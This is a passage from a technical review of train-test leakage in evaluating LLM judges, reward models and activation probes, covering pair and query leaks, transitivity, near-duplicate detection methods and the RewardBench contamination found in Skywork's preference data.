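The judges may have learned the answers to the training questions. Each question in these datasets has one correct answer, which a training comparison and its verdict reveal. The judge can then look for that answer in a new response to the same question. Balancing the labels can't prevent this, because it doesn't depend on base rates. It would also help the judge tell apart responses to familiar questions, which would raise within-query AUROC just as skill at judging would.

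The two tests use different questions, so a chance difference in difficulty could explain part of any one judge's drop, but it is less likely to explain a drop in nearly all of them. Singh and colleagues conclude from this result that a developer who knows which questions a judge will be tested on can gain a lot by training it on them.

### A comparison from ordinary text classification

Repeated inputs cause similar problems outside the evaluation of generated text. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) studied programs that assign standard commodity codes to purchases based on short descriptions, using 1.26 million purchase records from California and Washington State. Organisations often buy the same thing again, so under a row-level split about 61% of test descriptions also appear in training. The alternative split keeps all records with the same description together, ignoring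 differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing.

Gupta tested three word-frequency classifiers at four levels of detail on both datasets. The row-level split raised accuracy in all 24 comparisons, by 0.8 to 8.6 points. The table shows accuracy in per cent at the most detailed level, in the same format as before, with two other models for comparison.

| Classifier | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
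| Copies the code of the most similar training record | 43.0 / 34.5 (8.6) | 87.5 / 79.5 (8.0) |
| Naive Bayes, a simple model of word frequencies | 45.9 / 40.8 (5.1) | 78.9 / 76.4 (2.5) |
| Compares the text with the average record for each code | 23.3 / 21.9 (1.3) | 73.0 / 69.8 (3.2) |
| DistilBERT, a fine-tuned transformer | 43.8 / 40.4 (3.4) | 87.1 / 83.0 (4.1) |
| Always gives the most common code | 3.7 / 4.1 (−0.4) | 4.1 / 4.6 (−0.5) |

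The last classifier ignores the text, so it can't benefit from a repeated description. Its small changes show how much scores move just because the test set has a different mix of codes. The first classifier gains the most because it can return the code of an identical training record. On the Washington data, it looks as good as the transformer under the row-level split but scores 3.6 points lower under the grouped split.

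These are repeated inputs rather than different responses to a shared query, and a repeated description usually has the same code. The drops are no larger than those of the hallucination detectors, although one might expect this repetition to inflate scores more than a shared query does. One reason is that about 39% of the test descriptions were new even under the row-level split, whereas with ten responses per question, almost no eligible test row has a new question.

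Comparing the rows in a single row-level test whose query appeared in training with those whose query didn't can give a misleading estimate of leakage. In Gupta's results, Naive Bayes got 56.0% of the repeated California descriptions right and 31.9% of the new ones, a gap of 24 points, but grouping lowered its overall accuracy by only 5.1 points. Gupta points out that a grouped training set is more varied and that similar descriptions remain on both sides of the split. Also, descriptions that are new under a row-level split are mostly one-off purchases, whereas a grouped test set includes items that people buy all the time as well.

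Gupta founded a company that sells a spend-classification product. The comparison of splits uses only public data and released code, so others can check it.

### What governs the size of the difference

No single correction converts a row-level score into a query-level score, as Gupta also concludes, but the experiments suggest what makes the difference large or small.

How much scores change depends largely on how much the shared item reveals about the label. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, trained linear probes to detect wrong answers to questions about company reports. One of the datasets had one answer per question and about four questions per document. Putting questions about the same document on both sides of the split raised AUROC by up to 3 points. Knowing that a model misread one figure in a report gives only a weak hint about whether it will misread another. *Which Leakage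 Types Matter?* (2026) reports a gain of about 1 point from letting the same advertisement appear on both sides in data on clicks on online advertisements. Ten responses by one model to one question have much more in common, so putting them on both sides would probably raise scores more.

The number of responses per query determines how many test rows are exposed and how much the evaluator can learn about each query. In the earlier worked example, an evaluator that copied training labels scored about 76% with two responses per query and 80% of rows in training. If it copied the majority label, it would score about 85% with four responses and 90% with ten, so most of the inflation is present at four. These figures are only calculated, because Sharma and colleagues used ten responses per query throughout.

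The evaluator must also be able to memorize its training data. Size alone doesn't reliably predict this ability. The transformer in Gupta's study gained less than half as much on the California data as the classifier that copies its nearest neighbour, but among the judges, the largest model had the biggest drops. The amount of detail in the input may also matter. When Sharma and colleagues gave ACT-ViT 100 token positions instead of 20 on TyDiQA-GP with Qwen, the difference between the splits grew from 4.0 to 5.9 points.

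In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) found an even wider contrast between detectors. Their dataset has several questions about each of many scientists, and they compared a random split with one that keeps each scientist's questions together. With the random split, AUROC was about 14 to 22 points higher for a neural network that reads a model's hidden states, but only 1 to 5 points higher for their own detector. Their detector removes influential keywords from the question and measures how the model's preference between two answers changes. This change seems to depend less on who the question is about. The exact figures need some caution because the grouped scores come from cross-validation and the random ones from single held-out sets, and because the paper's text and table disagree on some of them.

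Even a very simple evaluator can get an inflated score if the training and test rows are nearly identical. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a probe whose AUROC was suspiciously close to 100% in a control experiment meant to contain no useful signal. Some activation vectors were exact or near copies of each other, and cross-validation had put copies in both the training and test sets. Keeping each set of copies in one fold removed the leak.

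Inflation tends to be smaller when there are many queries. With Qwen, HARP's score dropped by 11.9 points on TyDiQA-GP (302 eligible questions), 13.3 on NQ-Open (360), 7.6 on TruthfulQA (666) and 3.8 on TriviaQA (6,316). The other two detectors also had their smallest drops on TriviaQA. Thousands of questions are harder to memorise than a few hundred, and they give a detector more chance to learn patterns that hold for new ones. When LOTUS trained on 5% of the available TyDiQA-GP questions with Qwen, its query-level score was 74.1, compared with 87.8 for the full set. However, the datasets differ in other ways, and the pattern is weaker with LLaMA, where HARP lost about as much on TriviaQA as on TruthfulQA.

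Adding more responses to the same queries is no substitute for adding queries. An evaluation set with 100 queries and 50 responses to each has 5,000 rows but is a sample of only 100 queries. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) makes the same point about identifying drones from radio recordings that researchers cut into segments. In that task, the bias and variance of the estimated score depend on the number of separate recordings rather than the number of segments per recording.

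## What goes wrong when paired comparisons share a query?

When each row compares two responses to the same query, the query's general difficulty cancels out. But comparisons leak in ways that single responses don't, because the same response usually appears in several rows and one row can reveal the label of another.

If annotators compare every pair of K responses to a query, each response appears in K − 1 of the K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. Researchers may also store one comparison as two rows, either one for each direction or one for each of the preferred and rejected responses. *Pair leakage* occurs when rows from the same comparison, or comparisons that share responses, fall on both sides of a split. It can raise a score far above its correct value or lower it far below chance.

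### Mirrored rows

Developers often store a comparison in both orders, A against B and B against A, so that an evaluator doesn't learn to favour whichever response comes first. The two rows contain the same information. For a Bradley–Terry reward model,

σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)) = 1 − σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

so the model's error on one row is exactly its error on the other. If a row-level split puts one in training and the other in test, the developer is testing the model on a training example.

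The same is true of a linear probe on activation differences. Let h_A and h_B be a language model's activations for the two responses. A probe with weights w and no constant term computes w·(h_A − h_B) and picks A if the result is positive. Reversing the order of the responses only flips the sign, so a probe that classifies a training pair correctly must also classify the reversed pair correctly.

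With 80% of rows in the training set, about 80% of test rows have their mirror image there. If the labels were coin tosses and the probe had only memorised its training rows, it would get all of those test rows right and half of the others, for an accuracy of 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%.

Benchmarks built from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, have had the same problem on a large scale. WN18, a benchmark for predicting missing links, records both that Europe has Estonia as a part and that Estonia is part of Europe. According to *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2020), 4,658 of its 5,000 test facts had a reversed copy in training. A simple rule that exploited these reversals ranked the correct answer first 96.4% of the time, more often than the learned models did. In the FB15k benchmark, about 70% of test facts had a reversed copy.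 *VitaGraph* (2025) describes the same fault in biological data, where "A interacts with B" could be in training and "B interacts with A" in test. It reports a leakage ratio of 65.5% for one protein interaction task, a figure that also counts other kinds of duplicate.

### Separated partners

A developer can also turn each comparison into two single-response rows, one labelled "preferred" and the other "rejected". The two rows share a query, and in some datasets nearly all their text, but they always have opposite labels. If a row-level split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, an evaluator that copies the label of the most similar training row will be wrong whenever that row comes from the same comparison.

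The base rate is one half in every pair, so remembering it doesn't help the evaluator, but remembering a test response's partner does harm. When both responses in a pair are in training, their shared features occur with both labels, so the evaluator has to rely on the features that differ. But a test response's partner always appears in training without it, so the evaluator can link the shared features to the partner's label.

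Other balanced designs also produce scores below chance. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017), a paper on brain-imaging methods, describes a classifier that always predicts the most common label in its training data. If the two labels are equally common and the researcher holds out one row at a time, the classifier scores 0%, for the same reason that Bulut's leave-one-out score had a within-query AUROC of 0%.

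Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found that a row-level split had separated paired examples from NQ-Swap, a dataset with the same paired structure but no preferences. Each example has two versions, one of which has a false answer in place of the true one in the passage that accompanies the question. Yen trained linear probes on 852 activation vectors from the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to tell the two versions apart, with a separate probe for each layer. The layer 8 probe had an accuracy of 24.4% under the row-level split and 56% when both versions of each example stayed on the same side.

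Researchers often use held-out accuracy to choose which layer to probe, but Yen warns that a leaky split makes it useless for that choice. The leak probably distorts accuracy most in layers where the two versions look most alike, so it would also distort comparisons between layers. Yen wanted the probe to work on a different task too, and even accuracy from a clean split didn't show which layer would do better there. Layer 28 did better on that task than layer 20, although its clean accuracy on NQ-Swap was lower (82% against 88%).

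An accuracy of 24% is low enough to notice, but if separated partners lowered a stronger evaluator's accuracy from 90% to 70%, the score would look ordinary.

### A preference study with both leaks

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, corrects an earlier version of the study that had both mirrored rows and separated partners. Kirin tested whether a probe on a language model's activations can identify which of two replies a person preferred. The model was Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which runs its layers four times for every token. The data came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which a person chose between two final replies. The two conversations in each pair are identical up to the final reply.

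Kirin trained two linear probes. One used the difference between the two replies' activations, and the other classified each reply separately as preferred or rejected. In the first version of the study, the difference probe scored 84.5% and the single-reply probe 21.75%. Kirin took this as evidence that the model represents preference as a comparison between replies, not as a property of each reply.

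Both scores came from row-level splits. The difference probe's dataset contained every comparison in both directions. In the single-reply probe's dataset, 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set. For the corrected version, Kirin divided 40,000 pairs into 32,000 for training and 8,000 for testing, and kept both replies in each pair in the same set. On this split, the difference probe scored 61.5% (95% interval 60.5% to 62.6%) and the single-reply probe scored 54.9%.

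Part of the remaining gap arises because choosing between two replies is easier than labelling one alone. The single-reply probe scored 60.8% when Kirin used it to rank the two replies in each pair. The gap had now shrunk from 63 points to 0.7, with an interval that included zero. Linear probes could not have answered Kirin's question, because the difference probe computes w·h_A − w·h_B, which is the same as scoring each reply separately and subtracting. Kirin also trained two small neural networks, one that scores each reply separately and one that takes both together. They scored 64.9% and 65.6%, too close to answer the question.

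The figure of 21.75% roughly fits the explanation. If the 26% of test replies without a partner in training scored 54.9%, as in the clean test, then the other 74% scored about 10%, which means the probe gave about nine in ten of them their partner's label.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) supports the corrected figure. Its linear probes scored about 58–62% on HH-RLHF across several families of language models. It also cites an agreement rate of about 63% between annotators on this dataset, which should have cast doubt on the original 84.5%. Let a be the share of annotators who would prefer the first reply in a given pair. Two annotators who judge independently agree with probability

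a² + (1 − a)² = ½ + 2(a − ½)².

If a is the probability that an annotator prefers the first text in a pair, an average agreement of 63% means that (a − ½)² averages 0.065. The best possible prediction of one annotator's choice is correct with probability ½ + |a − ½|, which can't average more than ½ + √0.065, or about 75.5%. Even a perfect model of human preferences would therefore be expected to score well below 84.5% on these labels.

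Two other errors in the earlier versions had nothing to do with the split:

| Error | Evaluator affected | Score with the error | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored rows | Difference probe, version 1 | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Separated partners | Single-reply probe, version 1 | 21.75% | 54.9% |
| Position bias | Larger neural evaluator, version 1 | 95.2% | 64.7% |
| Truncation | Difference probe, version 2 | 56.5% | 60.6% |

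The position bias came from a test that always showed the preferred reply first. The evaluator had learned to favour the first reply, and in 75.8% of pairs it picked whichever one came first, in both orders. When Kirin repeated the test, the evaluator scored 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. Scoring every pair in both orders exposed this error. Keeping pairs together could not have exposed it, because the test pairs came from a separate part of HH-RLHF.

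Truncation lowered the score because the software shortened long conversations by cutting off the end, the only part that differs within a pair. As a result, 615 of the 8,000 test pairs became identical, another 34 were identical to begin with, and the scoring rule counted all of them as errors. Comparing the 84.5% in version 1 with the 56.5% in version 2 would therefore overestimate the leak.

Even the drop from 84.5% to 61.5% isn't a controlled measurement of the leak. Kirin did not repeat the row-level split on the new data. The old score came from only 1,000 examples, and Kirin found no record of how that experiment truncated its inputs.

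### Comparisons implied by other comparisons

Storing each comparison once prevents mirrored rows and separated partners, but comparisons can still leak through transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C in the training data, a test row that compares A with C has a predictable answer.

Suppose an annotator ranks K responses from best to worst without ties, and a researcher holds out one of the resulting comparisons while keeping all the others in training. If some third response lies between the two in the ranking, the training data show that the better one beats it and that it beats the worse one, so the answer follows. If the two responses are neighbours in the ranking, every other response beats both or loses to both, and the training data give no hint about their order. There are K − 1 pairs of neighbours among the K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, a share of 2/K. The training data therefore imply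 a share

1 − 2/K

of the held-out comparisons. With two responses nothing is implied, with four it is half, and with nine it is 78%.

An evaluator that memorized every training comparison but could not judge text would get all the implied comparisons right and half of the rest. Its accuracy would be (1 − 2/K) + ½ × (2/K) = 1 − 1/K, or 75% with four responses.

A random split also removes some links in these chains, so the fourth column of the table is based on an assumed 80% chance that each of the other comparisons is in training.

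| Responses (K) | Comparisons | Implied if all others are in training | Implied if 80% of others are in training | Accuracy from memory alone, all others in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 33% | 21% | 67% |
| 4 | 6 | 50% | 36% | 75% |
| 6 | 15 | 67% | 54% | 83% |
| 9 | 36 | 78% | 68% | 89% |

A reward model doesn't need to learn these chains separately. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that any model that gives each response a single number assumes transitivity. If training makes r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), then r(A) > r(C). A judge that takes both responses together can still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so it may benefit less.

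*Fake News Detection as Natural Language Inference* (2019) describes how one team exploited chains of this kind in a contest on detecting fake news. The task was to decide whether one sentence agreed with another, and some sentences appeared in both training and test pairs. If A agrees with B and B agrees with C, then A should agree with C, and this held for 99.9% of the training data. This rule and a similar one for disagreement gave the team labels for 6,888 test pairs without any classifier. These labels were 93% accurate, higher than the overall accuracy of any trained classifier in the contest. But substituting them for the predictions of the team's best classifier raised its total accuracy by only 0.04 points, so it probably already had most of those pairs right.

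Preferences are less consistent than agreement. Three responses form a circular triple if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If every comparison were a coin toss, a quarter of all triples would be circular. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) asked people which of two arguments was better and found that 96.2% of 892 fully compared triples were transitive. The study's design favoured consistency, since each label was the majority view of about 16 annotators and the study only used pairs with a clear difference in quality.

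Even a few circular triples weaken the leak. When a researcher holds out any one comparison from a circular triple, the other two imply the wrong answer. In a transitive triple, only one of the three comparisons can be inferred from the other two, and the implied answer is correct. If 3.8% of triples are circular, implied answers in sets of three would be right 0.962 / (0.962 + 3 × 0.038) ≈ 89% of the time.

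Ties weaken the leak further. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), crowd workers compared search results. 96% of triples were transitive when workers had to choose a winner, but only 75% were when they could declare a tie. If A tied with B and B tied with C, A tied with C only 32% of the time.

Language models used as judges also contradict themselves. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, found violations of transitivity in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for a smaller Llama model. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, cite evidence that such violations are more common when the items are close in quality. They also give a way to count circular triples without listing them. If every pair has been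 compared and response i wins s_i of its comparisons, the number of circular triples is

K(K − 1)(K − 2)/6 − Σ_i s_i(s_i − 1)/2.

A researcher can use this count to estimate how reliable the implied answers are in a particular dataset.

This noise doesn't help when the comparisons come from a ranking or from numerical scores, as in InstructGPT and *UltraFeedback*. Apart from ties, those comparisons are transitive by construction, even if the annotator was unreliable. Cleaning can have a similar effect on other datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or gives less weight to labels that create cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. This may well improve the training data, but it also makes the remaining comparisons better predictors of one another.

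### Responses that appear in several comparisons

Reusing responses across comparisons can also cause overfitting during training. In 2022, "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reported that InstructGPT's reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data when all the comparisons were shuffled together. Each prompt had up to nine ranked responses, so one pass could update the model on the same response as many as eight times.

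They solved this by putting all the comparisons for a prompt into a single element of a training batch. The model then processes each response once, and all the prompt's comparisons contribute to the same update. This needed much less computation, stopped the overfitting, and considerably improved accuracy on the validation data.

Batching changes how the model learns from comparisons but doesn't affect which ones end up in the test set, so a clean split is still necessary. The developers could see the overfitting because they had split their data by user, so no user appeared in both the training and validation sets. If they had split the shuffled comparisons at random, memorising the responses could have raised the validation score instead of lowering it.

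Research on predicting whether two proteins interact offers a useful way to describe this overlap. In *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions* (2012), Park and Marcotte divided test pairs into three classes: both proteins also appear in training pairs (C1), only one does (C2), or neither does (C3). They tested seven methods on yeast and human data, and the accuracy of every method differed significantly between classes. The methods generally did much better on pairs that shared proteins with the training data. One reason was that some proteins appear more often in interacting pairs than in the others, so a method can learn about a protein without learning anything about the pair.

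When Park and Marcotte split the pairs at random, C1 made up more than 99% of the test set. Among all possible pairs of human proteins, C1 made up only 19.2%, while C2 made up 49.2% and C3 made up 31.6%. Park and Marcotte recommended reporting accuracy separately for each class.

Test comparisons can also be classed by whether both, one or neither of their responses appear in training. Suppose a query has four responses and each of its six comparisons has an 80% chance of going to training. Each response in a test comparison is also in two other comparisons, so the chance that at least one of them is in training is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. Both responses therefore appear in training for 92% of test comparisons, one does for 8%, and neither does for about 0.2%. A reward model in use will mostly score responses written after its training, so nearly all of its comparisons will be between two unseen responses,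 and the test contains almost none of these.

Even when transitivity doesn't imply the result of a test comparison, a model can sometimes predict it from how a response did in training comparisons. Some datasets pair the best response to each query with each of the others. If A beats B and C in training, it doesn't follow that A beats D, but a reward model that has learned to give A a high score will predict that it does. Sometimes the pattern of comparisons is enough to predict a label without the text. *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* (2019) predicted the relation between two sentences using only records of which sentences the dataset compares with which. This worked on a wide range of datasets, but not on MultiNLI, where always guessing the most common label did better.

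### Why keeping pairs together isn't enough

Keeping each pair whole, as Kirin did, prevents leaks from mirrored rows and separated partners, but the other leaks remain whenever a query has more than one pair. Jahan and colleagues' dataset has 1.3 million comparisons on 300,000 questions, or about four per question. When a question has exactly four comparisons and a pair-level split puts 80% of pairs in training, nearly every test comparison shares its question with a training comparison. A row-level split has the same effect on four single responses.

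A split can still leak when no response appears in both the training and test data. Suppose a query has four responses and annotators compared only A with B and C with D. If the first comparison is in training and the second in test, they share no responses, and Park and Marcotte's scheme would put the test comparison in its strictest class. But a judge may already have learned the correct answer to the question from the first comparison, as Singh and colleagues' judges probably did from their training comparisons.

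| What the split keeps on one side | Mirrored rows and separated partners | Shared responses, including transitivity | Other responses to the same query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rows | Leak | Leak | Leak |
| Whole pairs | No leak | Leak | Leak |
| All comparisons linked by shared responses | No leak | No leak | Leak |
| Whole queries | No leak | No leak | No leak |

In practice, the last two splits are often the same. *Assessment of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Accuracy via Matching* (2020) addresses a similar problem in statistics, where researchers match similar people and then want to divide the matched pairs into folds. It notes that if the matches link everyone into one connected network, any division will break up at least one pair. The comparisons for a query usually form such a network because annotators rank all its responses together. But comparisons rarely link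 responses to different queries, so a researcher can nearly always separate whole queries without breaking up a pair.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) makes this a general rule for its preference data, which must be split by the natural unit that makes rows depend on each other, such as a prompt, question or contest, and never by row. The rule works only if the dataset identifies that unit correctly. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* trained a probe to pick the best of several candidate answers and meant to keep all the candidates for a question on the same side of the split. But 195 mathematics items had identifiers built from row numbers, which repeated across subjects, and these items crossed the split. The probe picked the best answer 66.9% of the time with those items included and 62.7% without them, although a change in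 how the study scores ties may explain a small part of the difference.

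## When are two differently worded prompts the same query?

Developers usually group rows by an identifier or by the exact text of the prompt, and both methods treat two wordings of the same question as two queries. If the split separates the two wordings, the query leaks much as it would under a row-level split. Prompts that ask for the same thing but differ in wording or formatting are *near-duplicates*, and a query-level split prevents this leak only if the developer finds them.

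### How prompts repeat without matching

In real chat logs, many near-duplicates come from templates that people reuse with small changes. WildChat is a collection of conversations between ChatGPT and members of the public. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) counted repeated seven-word phrases in the opening messages of WildChat's 478,498 English conversations and inspected the most frequent ones. One template appeared in 81,196 conversations (17%). Removing the near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations.

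Whether two versions of a template count as the same query depends on what an evaluator could learn from one and use on the other. "What is 15% of 80?" and "What is 35% of 60?" have different answers, so learning one answer doesn't reveal the other. But a language model probably gets both right about equally often, so an evaluator that has learned the base rate for one question can apply it to the other. Two paraphrases of the same question share both the base rate and the answer.

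Prompts can also repeat in another language. Two of the test sets for *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a safety classifier for Russian and English, contain the same 4,417 attacks, one set in Russian and the other in English. Its developers searched for overlap with the training data one language at a time, and found it in at least 27.1% of the Russian set but little of the English set. They warn that this doesn't show that the English set is independent of the training data, because a search within one language can't find an attack that the model has seen in the other. Multiple-choice questions can repeat with their options in a different order, or with "a." in place of "A)", as Zhilin Wang (2025) points out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*.

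When conversations have several turns, comparing prompts can mistake one query for several or several queries for one. Naous and colleagues cut each conversation into one sample for every user message and one for the ending, which turned 343,951 training conversations into 1,047,930 samples. Later samples from a conversation contain all the text of earlier ones, but their inputs aren't identical, so an exact comparison would treat them as different queries. Comparing only the first message fixes this but merges conversations that begin with the same greeting and then go in different directions. Naous and colleagues kept all of a user's conversations in the same part of the split, but the opening messages in the training and test parts still had a seven-word overlap of 4.19%.

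### Comparing the words

The simplest check is a normalised exact match. The developer converts every prompt to lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and looks for identical strings. This produces few false matches but misses any pair that differs by even one word. A variant that ignores digits also finds prompts that share a template but have different numbers. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) combined this variant with four other text checks to find overlapping mathematics problems, then reviewed the candidates and kept digit-insensitive matches only if the two problems had something specific in common.

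A looser method matches two prompts if they share at least one n-gram, which is a run of n consecutive words. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) contains the questions "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". These match when n is six, because they share "max voice in a goofy movie", but not when n is seven, because every seven-word run includes "plays" in the first question and "does" in the second.

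*MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, by Nathan Lambert, lists one prompt that begins "I want you to act as a novelist" and another that begins "I want you to act as a Tiktok Ads Keywords generator". They ask for quite different things, but their first seven words are the same, "I want you to act as a".

| Pair | Longest shared run | n = 6 | n = 7 | n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
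| Same question, one word changed | 6 words | Match | No match | No match |
| Different requests, same opening | 7 words | Match | Match | No match |

No value of n gets both pairs right. A small n flags boilerplate, while a large n misses short paraphrases.

Boilerplate also produces false positives. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) checked a benchmark of programming questions for 13-word runs that also occur in its training data. The check flagged 22.83% of the items in one part of the benchmark, but for most of those only the code overlapped. The paper attributes much of the overlap to recurring boilerplate code and to short generic titles such as "Copy an array". *LARK* (2026) compared mathematics and science problems by runs of eight characters and flagged 31 of 811 test problems, but the answer to the training problem did not carry over in any of them.

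*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a filter that can reduce such errors. It gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones and requires a closer match for short items. A phrase about a particular film would count for more than "I want you to act as a". According to the report, the filter won't find paraphrased or translated items.

### MinHash

MinHash is a fast way to estimate how much of their text two prompts share. It approximates the Jaccard similarity, which for two sets of n-grams A and B is

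J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

*INFUSER* (2026) used it as follows:

1. Normalise each text and list its 13-word runs.
2. Give every run a pseudo-random number with a hash function, and keep only the smallest number for each text. Each run in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the two texts have the same minimum with probability J.
3. Repeat this with 128 hash functions. The share of functions for which the minimums agree is an estimate of J.
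4. Use locality-sensitive hashing to find likely matches without comparing every pair, and keep those with an estimated J of at least 0.8.

Locality-sensitive hashing divides the 128 numbers into b bands of r numbers each. It compares two texts only if they agree on every number in at least one band, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − J^r)^b. With 16 bands of eight, a pair with J = 0.8 has a 95% chance of being compared, and a pair with J = 0.5 has a 6% chance.

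These settings suit long documents better than prompts. A 40-word prompt has 28 runs of 13 words, and changing one word in the middle alters 13 of them. The two versions then share 15 of 41 distinct runs, so J falls to 0.37. A prompt would need at least 129 words to stay at 0.8 after one such change. The check catches near-verbatim copies of long texts, but *INFUSER* notes that it is insensitive to paraphrases by design.

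Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much standard duplicate filters miss. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for "semantic duplicates" of test problems, a broader category than near-duplicates because it includes more general problems whose solution also solves the test problem. They then ran the filters on the pairs they found. MinHash combined with 13-word matching removed 0.09% of the pairs for CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, and none for MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks. All the filters together removed 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.57% of the MBPP pairs. Olmo's developers had already filtered the data for overlap with benchmarks, so the easiest duplicates to find were probably gone.

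### Comparing the meaning

An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, and prompts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The developer computes the cosine of the angle between two vectors and treats the prompts as near-duplicates if the cosine is above a threshold. This can find paraphrases, and also translations if the model is multilingual.

The similarity threshold has to come from labelled examples. In *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval*, Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues (2022) looked for training queries that repeated the topics of three test collections for search engines. One annotator labelled 100 pairs, and they chose 0.91 as the lowest threshold at which 90% of the matches were correct. Two annotators then reviewed the closest matches for each topic and judged 106 of 827 to be about something else. A threshold for one embedding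 model may not suit another. With the model Spiesberger and colleagues used, 60–85% of pairs above 0.8 were duplicates.

Embeddings also place different questions about the same subject close together. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) took 300 validation questions from ELI5, a dataset of questions that need long answers, and retrieved the seven most similar training questions for each. Annotators judged 39.5% of the pairs to be paraphrases, 47.8% to be different questions on similar topics, and the rest to be unrelated.

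A language model can make that distinction by reading both prompts. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) proposed such a detector after finding that existing methods missed test items with simple changes. But 10,000 prompts make about 50 million pairs, so developers normally use embeddings to select candidate pairs and use the language model only on those. Spiesberger and colleagues did this and checked the model's classifications against 190 pairs they had labelled themselves. The model identified at least 96% of the pairs they had labelled equivalent or identical and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. It did worse when one problem was only part of the other, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP.

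When duplicates are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most flagged pairs wrong. If one candidate pair in 100 were a true duplicate, a judge that missed 4% of duplicates and wrongly flagged 5.5% of other pairs would be right about only 15% of the pairs it flagged. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore had a stronger model check the flagged pairs. A weak classifier can also miss many duplicates. On the 300 ELI5 questions, human annotators found a paraphrase in the training data for 81%, while a small classifier trained on pairs of questions found one for 46%.

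### RewardBench and the Skywork data

RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the higher score to the better of two responses. In October 2024, a model from Skywork AI led its ranking. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had trained the model on about 80,000 preference pairs from seven public datasets (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024). More than a third of these pairs, 27,785, came from Magpie Ultra, whose makers gave the language model Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template and let it write the user's prompt.

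Lambert, one of RewardBench's maintainers, found that many of these supposedly new prompts matched prompts in the benchmark. He thinks Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the matching prompts, in which case the model may have reproduced them from memory.

Lambert's script lists every run of 7 to 13 words in each RewardBench prompt and in the first message of each training pair. It flags a training pair if that message shares even one run with a RewardBench prompt. By default, the script ignores one-letter words, so "I want you to act as a" counts as five words, too few to cause a match by itself.

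The script also gives each match a score, which equals the number of shared runs if no run repeats within a prompt. A shared stretch of m words, with m at least 13, contains m − n + 1 runs of length n. Summing over n = 7 to 13 gives 7m − 63. Lambert's three examples score 2,128, 350 and 294, which correspond to unbroken stretches of exactly 313, 59 and 51 words, so the prompts share long copied passages rather than boilerplate.

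The matches fell mainly in mathematics and coding:

| Group of RewardBench subsets | Matches in each subset | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Rust 53; JavaScript, Java, Python and Go 50 each; C++ 44 | 297 |
| Mathematics | 233 | 233 |
| Requests the model should refuse | Dangerous 32; offensive 31 | 63 |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | GPTInst 12; neighbor 12; manual 5; natural 5; GPTOut 2 | 36 |
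| AlpacaEval (general chat) | Easy 11; length 11; hard 10 | 32 |
| MT-Bench (general chat) | Medium 5; hard 5 | 10 |
| XSTest (refusals) | 2 | 2 |
| All | | 673 |

The total of 673 overstates the number of distinct questions. The coding subsets contain the same problems in six programming languages, so their 297 matches probably represent about 50 problems. The script also searches each part of the Skywork data separately, so a benchmark prompt with matches in two parts counts twice.

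The script flagged 5,402 training prompts. Lambert released a version of the dataset without any of them and added a warning to the leaderboard for models known to have trained on the original. Skywork's cleaned release, version 0.2, removed only the flagged pairs that came from Magpie Ultra. This reduced the flagged training prompts to 445, but the matches in RewardBench only fell to 460. Removing 4,957 prompts had therefore eliminated just 213 matches, or one for about every 23 prompts. Some of the removed prompts may have been duplicates, but many probably shared only a stock phrase with the benchmark.

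The script that found matches in Skywork's data also found matches for 800 RewardBench prompts in Preference 700K and for 381 in Nectar, two other popular preference datasets.

### What happened after cleaning

Liu and colleagues retrained both their reward models on version 0.2, and the overall scores went up slightly. The table also shows how the models trained on the original and cleaned data did on *RewardBench 2*, a later benchmark with mostly new prompts.

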